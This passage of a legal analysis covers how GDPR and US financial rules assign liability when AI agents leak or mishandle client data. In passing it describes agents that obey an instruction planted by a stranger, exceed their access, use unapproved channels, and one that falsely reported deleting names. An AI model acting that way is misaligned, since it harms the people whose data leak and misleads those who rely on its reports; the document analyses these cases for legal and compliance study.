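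The translation website case is even harder if the vendor hosts the agent. The vendor's software chose a recipient, which is an essential means, but it did so for the clinic's purpose. Since Article 28(10) refers to purposes *and* means, the better reading is that the vendor remains a processor, though it has still broken Article 28 by using another processor without authorisation. The clinic can't disclaim responsibility for its own processing just because its vendor misbehaved, since it had to choose a vendor with sufficient guarantees.

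### A patient's own agent

A patient might have an agent too. It searches her mailbox, finds the clinic's message and books the appointment. During the search, it also reads an email in which her sister mentions a miscarriage.

The GDPR does not apply when a person processes personal data in the course of a "purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)). This household exemption covers the patient, so she doesn't have to tell her sister about the agent or find a legal ground for letting it read the email. The AEPD leaves domestic use out of its guidance, though it notes that such use may still raise compliance issues.

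The exemption protects only the patient. Under Recital 18, part of the GDPR's introductory text, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. The company behind her agent therefore has duties, but it is hard to say which. If the company is only her processor, the patient is the controller, and because the GDPR exempts her, nobody has to inform the sister. The Data Protection Commission is worried about people in the sister's position, who probably don't know that an agent is reading what they wrote.

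A regulator could avoid that gap by treating the company as a controller, at least where it decides how long the agent remembers the sister's email and which other companies receive it. That seems right for most mass-market agents, whose users choose from a few settings and could not say where their data go. The company can reply that the user decides what to connect and ask for, and the ICO observes that many agents let the person deploying them control which information they can access. But the patient can't use an access setting to control how long the company keeps the email.

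The patient can also lose the exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice refused it to a Swedish church volunteer who had put colleagues' details on a public website, because an indefinite number of people could read them. In *Ryneš* (2014), it refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. If a private person's agent named people on the open web, much as one of the laboratory agents named six researchers, its owner would probably become a controller with full duties for a post she never asked for. The exemption also wouldn't cover her if she used the agent for freelance bookkeeping.

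### Two firms' agents exchanging customer data

Suppose the insurer also uses an agent. The clinic's agent submits a claim, the insurer's agent requests two years of records, and the clinic's agent sends them within a second. No employee at either company reads the exchange.

The AEPD's example of a clinic that reports treatment costs to an insurer suggests that the two are separate controllers. The clinic is responsible for what its agent disclosed, and the insurer for what its agent requested and kept. Each needs its own legal basis, and neither can defend an excessive transfer by blaming the other's agent. Their purposes differ, since the clinic wants payment and the insurer wants to check the claim, so they don't become joint controllers merely because their agents can exchange data.

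Suppose the agents, after arguing over many claims, start keeping a shared file on patients whose claims often cause disputes. Both companies benefit, and the file could not exist without both agents, so this looks like the complementary decisions that make companies joint controllers. But no human at either company made such a decision, and Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree who informs patients and who answers their requests. In the Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice held that companies can be joint controllers without a formal arrangement. A regulator could therefore find both companies jointly responsible for the file and fault them for having no arrangement. The companies could fairly argue that neither took part in determining anything, but that argument would weaken once someone had seen the file and let the agents keep using it.

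If both companies in this exchange instead rented their agents from one vendor, the vendor would be a processor for each and would have to keep their instructions separate. If it merged the companies' records to help the agents settle claims faster, it would be in the same position as the vendor that pools memory.

### Whether the roles survive long supply chains

The case for keeping the existing roles is that they depend on whose purpose the processing serves, and a purpose usually belongs to somebody. An agent may call twenty services to get a clinic's claim paid, but the purpose is still the clinic's. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about online advertising, where personal data already passes through long chains of companies. It found that agents "don't create a new set of data protection requirements" and that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility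 by having an agent do the work.

A controller may struggle to know which companies process data for an AI agent and in what role. Burges Salmon's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI key takeaways for organisations* describes agents as relying on many integrated tools and interfaces, which create layered chains of processing. Each company's role has to be settled for each operation, because the same company can be a processor when it answers a prompt and a controller when it trains a model on that prompt. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, calls for a case-by-case analysis of who is a controller, joint controller or processor even for web scraping, a much simpler activity.

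In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB also said that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times. An agent that finds a new tool during a task immediately makes that list out of date. Contracts may not help much either. The ICO found that advertisers increasingly depend on suppliers for information about how data is processed, and it wants advertisers to have evidence, not just labels or contractual assurances. A clinic with one office manager has little power to demand such evidence from a model developer three contracts away.

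The second argument is a strong objection to how the duties work in practice, but a weaker one to the controller and processor roles themselves. The clinic will nearly always be a controller for the tasks it gave its agent. It can no longer realistically be expected to know every recipient in advance, but it still wouldn't know where the data went if the vendor were called a joint controller.

AEPD suggests using agents to monitor changes in suppliers' contracts and terms of service. This might help with paperwork, but the monitoring agent would need supervision and perhaps another vendor. Using fewer suppliers is more reliable. If an agent runs entirely on the clinic's own machines and uses no outside services, AEPD sees no need to analyse roles further. Few clinics could work that way, since the insurer's portal is an outside service. A clinic can still stop its agent from adding companies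 to the chain on its own.

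## Fault, fines and compensation under the GDPR

The Spanish clinic will nearly always be the controller of what its agent does, but it is not liable for every leak, because the GDPR requires appropriate security, not perfect security. A regulator can order the clinic to change how its agent works without showing that anyone was careless, but it must show intention or negligence before it can fine the clinic. A patient seeking compensation has an easier task, because the law presumes that the controller was at fault.

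| Consequence | Fault needed | Who proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Reprimand, order or ban on processing | None | – |
| Fine | Intention or negligence | The regulator |
| Compensation | Presumed | The controller must prove it was not responsible |

Liability for fines therefore works much like negligence, while liability for compensation is closer to strict liability. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has settled much of this since 2023, in cases about hackers, a landlord, a mobile app and unwanted advertising. None of these cases involved an AI agent, so they apply to agents only by analogy.

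### What counts as appropriate security

Article 5(1)(f) makes security one of the GDPR's basic principles. Under Article 32, controllers and processors must take security measures that suit the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purposes of the processing. Where appropriate, they must test those measures regularly. Article 25 requires the controller to build data protection into its systems and to ensure that, by default, they process only the data necessary for each purpose. An agent whose login gives it access to every patient's chart hardly meets that requirement. Article 25 does not bind software makers as such, so the clinic has to find a product that lets it comply.

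The main ruling on security, the CJEU's *Case C-340/21* (2023), arose from an attack on Bulgaria's tax agency. In July 2019 the media revealed that intruders had entered the agency's computers and published personal data online. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and one of them sued for 1,000 leva (about €510). The agency replied that it had taken all necessary measures and that the attackers were not its employees.

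The CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the controller's security was inappropriate, because the GDPR is meant to manage risks, not eliminate them. But the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. The national court must identify the risks and assess whether the measures suited them, including how the controller applied those measures and their practical effect. An expert's report does not automatically settle the question.

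A privacy instruction alone would probably not be enough, because the court has to look at practical effects and such instructions had little effect in the tests by Staab and colleagues. The planning procedure from those tests is harder to assess, because it made the agent much slower and Article 32 lets the clinic consider cost.

Restricting the agent's access is easier to defend. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies "privilege minimization outside the generative model" as a particular challenge for agents under the EU's AI Act. This means ordinary software limits what the agent can do, so the limits hold even if the model ignores its instructions. This approach also fits Article 32 well. A clinic that had such limits, tested them and still suffered a leak would have a decent case.

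The ruling on the tax agency concerned access by a "third party", meaning someone outside the controller, the processor and the people working under them. That covers the stranger in failure A, but nobody attacks the clinic in failure B. *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024) is a closer precedent for failure B. Staff at a German electronics shop gave a customer's contract papers, which included his income and bank details, to another customer who had jumped the queue. The CJEU held that the staff's mistake did not in itself prove that the shop's security was inappropriate.

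An agent that attaches the wrong pages has made a similar mistake, but the comparison probably understates the clinic's fault. A shop assistant may never repeat a slip, while an agent with the same model, settings and access is likely to repeat its error on other claims. One leak by an agent is therefore better evidence of poor safeguards than one slip by an employee.

### Notice within 72 hours

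The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, for example, the loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Under Article 33, the controller must notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

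The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator is far shorter than HIPAA's 60 days, and the duty applies regardless of how many people the breach affects. The EDPB considers a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. An unread entry in the agent's log would not meet that test, so the deadline would not start until the clinic learned of the breach. But a clinic that never reads the log may be violating the security requirements in Article 32.

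In failure A, the clinic would have to notify both the regulator and the forty patients whose files went to the stranger. In failure B, it might not have to notify anyone if the insurer promptly confirmed that it had deleted the extra pages, but it would still have to document the breach. In failure C, where one patient's debts appeared in another's letter, it should notify the regulator and probably the patient whose debts were disclosed. Tonekaboni and colleagues complain that leaks with very different risks may receive similar legal treatment once the information falls within a protected category. That complaint applies less to the notification rules, which depend on the risk.

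"Silent" access is harder to classify. The Council of the EU's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024) reproduces a ruling about a German savings bank whose employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without a proper reason. The bank notified the regulator but not the customer, relying partly on the employee's written confirmation that she had not copied the data or passed them on. The regulator accepted that this was not a high-risk breach, imposed no fine and asked the bank to keep its access logs for longer than three months. The CJEU held that a regulator need not use its corrective powers when this is not necessary to put the problem right.

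A clinic could not rely on a written assurance from its agent, because one of the laboratory agents reported that it had deleted people's names when the names were still in its current session. The clinic would need logs showing what data the agent read and where it sent that data, so short log retention periods would hurt its case more than the bank's.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would relax the notification rules. It would extend the deadline to 96 hours and focus the threshold on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The package would also create a single place to report cybersecurity and data incidents, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection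 supervisor supported the longer deadline and higher threshold, as Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports.

None of these changes had become law by August 2026, so the 72-hour rule remained in force. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating the text in May. The campaign group EDRi wants legislators to reject the package, although in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) it welcomed an early compromise that dropped several changes to the GDPR. The higher reporting threshold would matter more for agents than the extra day. Many agent leaks, like failure B, send a few surplus pages to a respectable recipient, and regulators might no longer hear about such leaks.

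### A fine requires fault

Article 83 sets two maximum fines. For failures under Articles 25, 32 and 33, the limit is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For violations of the basic principles in Article 5, the limit is €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher. Poor security can violate both Article 32 and Article 5(1)(f), so a regulator can often apply the higher limit. A small clinic would be fined far less, because fines must be proportionate. A Spanish public hospital would generally face no fine, because the GDPR lets countries exempt public bodies and Spain has largely done so.

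The leading case on fault is *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). In June 2017, Berlin's regulator found that a large landlord was archiving tenants' data without checking whether it still needed the data. The regulator told the company to erase the documents, but they were still there in March 2019. It fined the company €14,385,000, but a Berlin court closed the case because German law required an offence by an identifiable person.

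The CJEU held that a regulator can fine a company without identifying the individual who broke the rules. The company is liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its managers did not know about them. But the regulator can fine the company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. A company meets this condition if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not realise that it was breaking the GDPR.

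When an agent ignores its instructions, the result depends on which conduct the regulator penalises. Penalising the email is riskier, because nobody at the clinic knew about it and the agent has no knowledge that the law could attribute to the clinic. The CJEU referred to "any other person" acting for the company, and an agent is not a person. The regulator would be much safer penalising the decision to give the agent access to every chart and an unrestricted mailbox, because the office manager made that decision knowingly.

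The landlord in *Deutsche Wohnen* kept the data long after the regulator had objected, and the regulator treated the violation as intentional. A clinic whose agent leaked a chart in its second week of use would have a much better argument that it had made a reasonable mistake. If the clinic left the agent running unchanged and it leaked again, the clinic's position would be closer to the landlord's.

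### Fines for a vendor's agent

When the vendor runs the agent, the clinic may want to blame the vendor. The CJEU dealt with this in *Case C‑683/21* (2023), decided on the same day as *Deutsche Wohnen*, which concerned the Lithuanian health centre and its Covid-19 app. The app collected data from 3,802 people. Lithuania's regulator fined the centre €12,000 and the app's developer €3,000.

The CJEU held that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor did on its behalf. The controller is not liable if the processor:

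- processed the data for its own purposes,
- processed them in a way that was incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements the controller had set, or
- processed them in a way to which nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented.

The second exception is the clinic's best argument in failure B, because the clinic had told the vendor's agent to send only the visit record and the agent sent the whole chart. But the CJEU linked all three exceptions to Article 28(10), which covers processors that determine purposes and means, and a vendor whose software malfunctioned has made no such decision. A regulator could reply that the exceptions are for vendors that depart from the arrangement, not for those that carry it out badly. The exception's wording still leaves room for the clinic's reading. A court that adopted that reading would be more willing to treat the vendor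 as a controller after an unauthorised upload than the text of Article 28(10) suggests.

The exception also depends on how precise the clinic's instructions were. IAPP's *The CJEU rules on the liability of controllers* points out that unclear instructions make it hard to show that a processor departed from them. People often give agents a goal, such as "get this claim paid", instead of detailed steps, and almost anything the agent does might fit within that goal. A clinic that gives its agent more freedom is therefore less able to use the exception. Even if the exception applies, a regulator could still fine the clinic for choosing an unsuitable vendor or neglecting its own security.

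Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads the case as the CJEU's first ruling on responsibility for AI tools, but acknowledges that the judgment never mentions AI. That reading stretches the facts, because people at the health centre helped write the app's questions and the app only collected the answers.

### When a controller can avoid compensation

Under Article 82, a person can claim compensation if an infringement of the GDPR caused them damage. A controller escapes liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The CJEU calls this a fault-based regime, but requires the controller to prove that it was not at fault.

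In *juris* (2024), a German lawyer told a legal database company called juris in November 2018 to stop using his data for marketing, but he still received advertising leaflets in January and May 2019. The company argued that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might have disobeyed instructions. The CJEU held that this was not enough. Controllers must make sure that their staff follow instructions, and the right to compensation would lose much of its force if they could simply blame an employee. Lambert (2026), in *Art 82 (1) GDPR*, finds it surprising that the company made this argument.

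The clinic's argument that its agent ignored an instruction looks even weaker, because an employee has a will of her own, whereas the clinic or its vendor chose the agent's model, settings and tools. Still, *juris* does not strictly cover agents. The CJEU relied on Article 29, which concerns people acting under the controller's authority, and Article 32(4), which refers to a "natural person". The clinic could argue that neither provision applies to software. That would help it little, because the agent's acts would then be the clinic's own processing, and the clinic would have no disobedient subordinate to blame.

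William Fry's *Train Don't Blame* contrasts *juris* with the *Morrisons* case, in which an employee published his colleagues' payroll data. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain was not vicariously liable because the employee was pursuing a personal vendetta. A clinic would struggle to rely on that decision, since an agent that attaches too many pages to a claim is still doing the clinic's work of getting it paid.

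How close compensation comes to strict liability depends on whether the CJEU's reasoning about hackers or about employees applies. When outsiders steal data, the controller is liable only if it made the theft possible by failing in a duty under the GDPR, particularly its duty of security. It can avoid liability by showing that its safeguards were reasonable. When someone under its authority causes the breach, the controller must show that no violation of Articles 5, 24 or 32 caused the damage. Article 5 also requires controllers to limit data to what is necessary. In failure B, sending the whole chart violates that principle however good the clinic's safeguards were, and that violation directly causes the patient's damage, so the clinic would have almost no defence under the reasoning about employees.

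Failure A resembles the attack on the tax agency because a stranger planted the instruction, but it also resembles an employee's mistake because the clinic's own agent sent the files. The comparison with the attack seems better if the agent had narrow access and the attacker found a new way around good filters. If an ordinary email got the agent to send out forty charts, the clinic should lose under either approach.

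In failure D, the insurer whose system the agent entered may also owe its customers compensation. Like the tax agency, it would have to show that its security was appropriate even though it left a working password exposed. The clinic could be liable for the same damage because its agent read the data without any legal ground.

The vendor's liability is narrower. As the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains, a processor owes compensation only if it breached duties that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or contrary to the controller's lawful instructions. An agent that ignored the clinic's instructions may well meet the second condition, so those instructions could help the patient sue the vendor even though they do little to protect the clinic. If both companies are responsible, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover a share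 from the other.

### What a patient can recover

A person claiming compensation under the GDPR must prove that they suffered damage. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), a man claimed €1,000 for distress after the Austrian postal company used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings and linked him to a particular party. The CJEU held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. It also held that national courts may not require the harm to reach a minimum level of seriousness, so a small harm counts if the claimant can prove it.

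In the tax agency case, the CJEU held that fear of future misuse of data can itself be damage if the national court finds it well founded in the circumstances. The claimant was afraid that criminals might misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her. Losing control of data for a short time can also count as damage. But in *MediaMarktSaturn*, where staff recovered the papers within about half an hour, the CJEU held that a purely hypothetical risk does not count if the recipient never learned what the data were.

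The closest case to an agent's misdirected message is *Quirin Privatbank* (2025). An employee of a German bank sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person on a professional network. That person knew the applicant and forwarded the message to him. The CJEU held that fear or annoyance can be non-material damage if the claimant proves that the infringement caused these feelings and their negative consequences. It also held that the bank's degree of fault could not affect the amount of compensation.

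In failure A, the patients could reasonably fear misuse, since a stranger had made an effort to get their files. In failure B, a patient whose extra pages reached an insurer would have a claim if staff had read them and she was upset, but probably not if the insurer could prove that nobody had opened the file. If an AI agent at the insurer had read it instead, her claim would raise a question the CJEU has not decided, which is whether software can "learn" what data contain. The answer may depend on whether the agent kept or used the data.

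National courts set the amounts, which tend to be small. In November 2024, in a case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for mere loss of control. At that rate, if every patient affected claimed, a leak of forty files would cost the clinic €4,000 and a leak of all 4,000 patients' files would cost €400,000. Patients whose diagnoses reached a hostile stranger should get more. But compensation under Article 82 may not punish the controller. In *juris*, the CJEU ruled that neither the criteria for fines nor the number of infringements may increase the award, so a clinic would not owe a patient more because it had ignored three earlier leaks.

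### Fines on processors and vendors

UK and EU regulators have rarely pursued processors directly. DAC Beachcroft described "barely any enforcement action" against them since May 2018. Two British fines have since made processors a more realistic target. The UK is outside the CJEU's jurisdiction, but its version of the GDPR has much the same security and compensation rules.

In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced Computer Software Group £3.07 million, its first fine on a processor under the UK GDPR. Advanced supplied software to the National Health Service and other organisations. In August 2022, attackers entered its health subsidiary's systems through a customer account that lacked multi-factor authentication. They took the data of 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people who received care there. The fine, reduced from a proposed £6.09 million, came to about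 £39 per person.

In October 2025 the ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a March 2023 cyberattack that affected 6.6 million people. The fine came to about £2 per person, and £6 million of it was imposed on the subsidiary that administered pensions for other organisations. Capita's systems raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. The ICO had proposed a fine of £45 million but reduced it after Capita made representations and agreed to settle.

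Both cases concerned ordinary security failures by companies that, like agent vendors, held data for many customers. A delay like Capita's would be even more damaging with an agent, which can send many emails in 58 hours. But attackers broke in from outside in both cases, so neither fine shows how the ICO would treat a vendor whose agent disclosed data on its own.

In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the best-known European fine on an AI company. Italy's data protection authority had announced the €15 million fine on OpenAI in December 2024, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for informing people poorly. The authority also faulted OpenAI for failing to notify it of a breach in March 2023, when a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The breach resembles failure C, although ChatGPT was then a chatbot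 and its memory played no part.

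## Customer data and required records in financial firms

A US brokerage has to keep its clients' data confidential. It also has to keep complete records of its business so that regulators can check what it told its clients. An AI agent can cause the firm to breach either duty. Logging everything the agent does helps with the records but creates more confidential data to protect.

Suppose a small brokerage rents an agent from a vendor to answer client emails. The agent looks up balances and tax forms, replies to simple questions and passes orders to a human broker. If it sends one client's statement to another, the brokerage has a confidentiality problem. The brokerage has a records problem if a client asks for an answer by text and the agent finds and uses a texting service that the brokerage does not archive, even if the answer is correct and goes to the right person.

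### Gramm-Leach-Bliley and its regulators

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to protect their customers' personal information. Congress left the details to several regulators, so a firm's duties depend on its type. Banks follow guidelines from the banking regulators. Brokerages, funds and registered investment advisers follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation S-P. Most other financial firms follow the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule (16 CFR part 314). These firms include tax preparers and retailers that issue their own credit cards, as Wilson Elser's *FTC's New Data Breach Notification Requirement* explains.

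A firm generally has to notify customers and let them opt out before it shares their nonpublic information with an unaffiliated company. The Act makes an exception for companies that help the firm serve those customers, so the brokerage can send client data to the agent's vendor without offering each client an opt-out. The vendor may use the data only for that work, and may pass it on only if the brokerage could lawfully have done so. A vendor that used the clients' emails to train a product for general sale would probably violate the limit on use.

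The Act also makes it a crime to obtain customer information by lying to "an officer, employee, or agent" of a financial institution. Legislators were thinking of fraudsters who phone a bank and pretend to be customers. In failure A the stranger deceives software, which is probably not an "agent" in this sense, so a prosecutor might have to rely on a different offence.

### The Safeguards Rule

The FTC rewrote its rule in *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), and the last of the new requirements took effect in June 2023. A firm must have a written security programme, a qualified person in charge of it and a risk assessment. It must give each user access only to the customer information they need, encrypt the data and log what users do. It must dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless the firm has a legal or legitimate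 business reason to keep it.

The rule requires a firm to take reasonable steps to choose service providers (outside companies that handle its customer data) that can protect the data, to require them by contract to do so, and to reassess them periodically. The duty to reassess is new, and it suits agents well because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so an assessment from the year before may have covered a different product.

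The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023) also requires firms, since 13 May 2024, to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired the unencrypted information of 500 or more consumers without authorisation. The authorisation has to come from the person the data describe, so a disclosure can count even if nobody hacked the firm. If a tax preparer's AI agent emailed 600 clients' returns to the wrong accountant, the firm would have to tell the FTC.

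### Regulation S-P

The SEC's 2024 amendments to Regulation S-P now bind every firm the regulation covers. Larger firms have had to comply since 3 December 2025 and smaller ones, such as advisers that manage less than $1.5 billion, since 3 June 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Regulation S-P June 3, 2026 Compliance Deadline for Smaller Investment Advisers*. Russ and Connors (2026) reported in *Regulation S-P Amendments* that the SEC would prioritize compliance in its examinations later in the year.

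The brokerage must have a programme for detecting and responding to unauthorised access to customer information. If someone has, or probably has, accessed or used a client's sensitive information without authorisation, the brokerage must notify that client within 30 days of learning of the incident. It can skip the notice if it investigates and finds that nobody is reasonably likely to use the information in a way that causes "substantial harm or inconvenience" (quoted in Mondaq's *New SEC Cybersecurity Rules Begin to Take Effect*).

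If forty clients' statements went to a stranger in failure A, the brokerage would almost certainly have to notify all forty, since Regulation S-P sets no minimum number of affected clients. In failure B, a client asks the agent to send one tax form to his accountant, and it sends ten years of statements. If the accountant confirms that she has deleted the rest, the brokerage could reasonably decide that it doesn't need to notify the client.

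Failure C, in which a reply to one client mentions another client's name and balance, is less obvious. Information is sensitive only if its exposure could create a reasonably likely risk of substantial harm or inconvenience, and the SEC's examples are mostly identifiers and credentials, such as Social Security numbers and access codes. The brokerage might decide that a balance does not qualify, though the client may well disagree.

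### How a service provider differs from a business associate

Under the financial rules, the main duty stays with the financial firm, whereas a clinic's vendor is usually a business associate under HIPAA and answers directly to the regulator for its own security.

| | HIPAA business associate | Service provider, Safeguards Rule | Service provider, Regulation S-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers to the regulator for the vendor's security | The vendor, and sometimes the clinic | The financial firm | The financial firm |
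| Written contract | Compulsory, with set terms | Compulsory, must require safeguards | Not compulsory, but the firm must have oversight procedures |
| Vendor's subcontractors | Covered all the way down the chain | Not service providers of the firm | Not service providers of the firm |
| Vendor's deadline for reporting a breach to its customer | 60 days | None in the rule | 72 hours |

The subcontractor row matters a great deal for agents because both financial rules define a service provider as a company that handles customer information while serving the financial firm "directly". The brokerage's vendor fits that definition, but the model developer serves the vendor, so the brokerage has no express duty to oversee the developer. The brokerage still has to protect its clients' data wherever the data goes, and it would be wise to ask which model the vendor uses.

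The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than HIPAA's. If the vendor and the brokerage each take the maximum time, a client learns of a breach 33 days after the vendor discovers it, compared with 120 days for a patient. However, the vendor's deadline applies to a breach of security that gives someone unauthorised access to its customer information system. If the agent attaches the wrong file, the vendor can argue that it has nothing to report because nobody breached its security. The brokerage should therefore require the vendor by contract to report misdirected messages too.

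Most of the vendor's risk comes from its customers. A brokerage can sue the vendor for breach of contract or stop using its agent, while the SEC would normally pursue the brokerage. But some vendors are themselves financial institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, because the Act's definition includes companies whose business is processing financial data. A vendor that sells agents only to brokerages and lenders might therefore fall directly under the FTC's Safeguards Rule, which the FTC has already applied to a data company.

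### Ascension and Morgan Stanley

Ascension Data & Analytics, a Texas company, analysed mortgages for related investment businesses. In 2017 it hired a vendor to convert scanned mortgage documents into text, a job that a firm might now give to an agent. According to the FTC's *Ascension Data & Analytics, LLC; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), the documents concerned 37,000 mortgages and contained data on 60,593 people, including Social Security numbers, account numbers and credit files. The vendor misconfigured a cloud server, so for a year anyone who worked out its address could download the contents, and 52 unauthorised computers accessed it.

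The FTC brought its case against Ascension, not the vendor. It alleged that Ascension had not checked whether the vendor could protect the documents, had not required it to do so by contract, and had carried out no risk assessments before September 2017. Ascension paid nothing, but a 20-year order required it to run a security programme, have it assessed every two years for ten years, and have a senior manager certify compliance annually.

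Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented because the settlement neither compensated the victims nor penalised anyone. He acknowledged that the FTC could not impose a civil penalty for this kind of offence, and suggested bringing in state regulators that could. Commissioner Noah Phillips called it "a strong case and a good result".

The vendor, OpticsML, objected that the settlement wrongly shifted the blame to it. The FTC (2021) replied that it had investigated for several more months and found nothing that contradicted its complaint, so it made the order final without changes. A vendor can thus avoid a penalty but still have its mistakes described in someone else's case, with little opportunity to defend itself.

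The SEC's case against Morgan Stanley Smith Barney concerned old equipment. According to the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022), the firm hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of thousands of hard drives and servers. The moving company sold thousands of the devices, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customer data still on them. Another 42 servers went missing from local offices, where the firm's devices could encrypt data but the firm had left the encryption off for years.

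The failures affected about 15 million customers, so the $35 million penalty came to about $2.33 per customer. Morgan Stanley neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In both cases the regulator faulted the firm for supervising its vendor badly. Neither rule makes a firm liable for everything its vendor does. If the brokerage had vetted the agent's vendor, restricted the agent's access and tested it regularly, a leak alone would not prove a violation. That standard is close to negligence, and the records rules are stricter.

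### What a brokerage has to keep

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a brokerage must make, such as a record of each order, and Rule 17a-4 governs how long it must keep them and in what form. The rules date from 1940, according to the SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025). Rule 17a-4(b)(4) requires a brokerage to keep, for at least three years, "originals of all communications received and copies of all communications sent" that relate to its "business as such". These include internal memoranda and any approvals of what the brokerage sends.

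A broker-dealer must store required electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system with an audit trail that can recreate the original after a change. An agent with permission to delete emails is therefore a risk even if it never discloses anything, because it could delete records the firm must keep.

The counterpart for investment advisers, Rule 204-2, requires them to keep records for at least five years. It covers fewer communications, only those about particular subjects, including recommendations, advice, orders and movements of money or securities. If an adviser's AI agent emails a client only to say when the office closes, the adviser probably doesn't have to keep the email.

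The SEC does not have to prove that a brokerage lost a record intentionally or even carelessly. A brokerage that chose its archive carefully can still violate the rule if its AI agent sends messages through a channel the archive does not capture.

### Which prompts, outputs and logs are records

As of July 2026, neither the SEC nor the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises brokerages under the SEC, had stated whether a prompt or its output is a record, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026). Some of what the brokerage's agent produces is still easy to classify:

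| Item | Likely status under Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|
| Email between the agent and a client | Record |
| A broker's approval of an email the agent drafted | Record |
| An order the agent passes to a broker | Record |
| A summary of a complaint that the agent sends to staff | Probably a record, as an internal communication |
| An employee's prompt to the agent, and the reply | Unsettled |
| Notes the agent stores in its own memory | Unsettled |
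| The agent's search of the client database | Probably not a communication |

Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* sets out the arguments on whether the rule covers prompts. One argument against coverage is that people communicate with other people, and typing a prompt is more like giving a command to a spreadsheet. Another is that a prompt about compliance may be unrelated to the firm's "business as such". The rule also specifically mentions "inter-office memoranda and communications", which might imply that it excludes other one-sided messages.

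The last two arguments look weak. In February 2026 a federal court in Illinois rejected a similar attempt by the brokerage Arete Wealth Management to exclude text messages about compliance. The argument from inter-office memoranda depends on reading "including" as introducing a complete list, which lawyers usually don't do.

On the other side, a prompt to an online model goes to another company, whose staff may read it. FINRA already holds firms responsible for communications that AI generates for the public. Diamond and Sheridan's best argument is that the exchange may be the only evidence of how the firm reached a decision. This argument is even stronger for an agent, because no employee can later explain why it told a client to wait before selling. But usefulness to an investigator can't be the only test, or the rule would cover every web search a broker makes.

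It is sensible to treat an employee's exchange with the agent about a client's account as a record, because it serves the same purpose as a memo to a colleague. The prompts that the software assembles and sends to the model at each step look more like a program's internal workings. A court could disagree, and a brokerage can't recover prompts it has deleted.

The agent's messages to clients also have to be classified. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) notes that chatbot outputs may count as correspondence or as retail or institutional communications. Under FINRA's rules, a message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a senior supervisor generally has to approve it before use. An agent that sends 26 retail clients the same explanation of a market fall within that period could produce a retail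 communication without anyone noticing.

### The messaging fines

The SEC has punished firms far more heavily for failing to keep business messages than for most data leaks. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan's brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because staff had discussed business on personal phones and the firm had not kept the messages. In September 2022, 16 firms agreed to pay a total of more than $1.1 billion for similar failures. By autumn 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties.

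Morgan Stanley Smith Barney was one of the 16 firms. It and a sister company agreed to pay $125 million for failing to keep records of messages, a week after the $35 million settlement over 15 million customers' data. The SEC did not have to show that the missing records had harmed any client.

The agent that finds its own texting service would repeat this failure, perhaps on a larger scale, because it can contact hundreds of clients in an afternoon. But the fines are a less reliable guide to the risk in 2026 than in 2024. Commissioner Hester Peirce has criticised the campaign as overreach, and Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC is unlikely to seek large penalties over unsaved AI prompts under the current administration, though they warn that it might under a later one.

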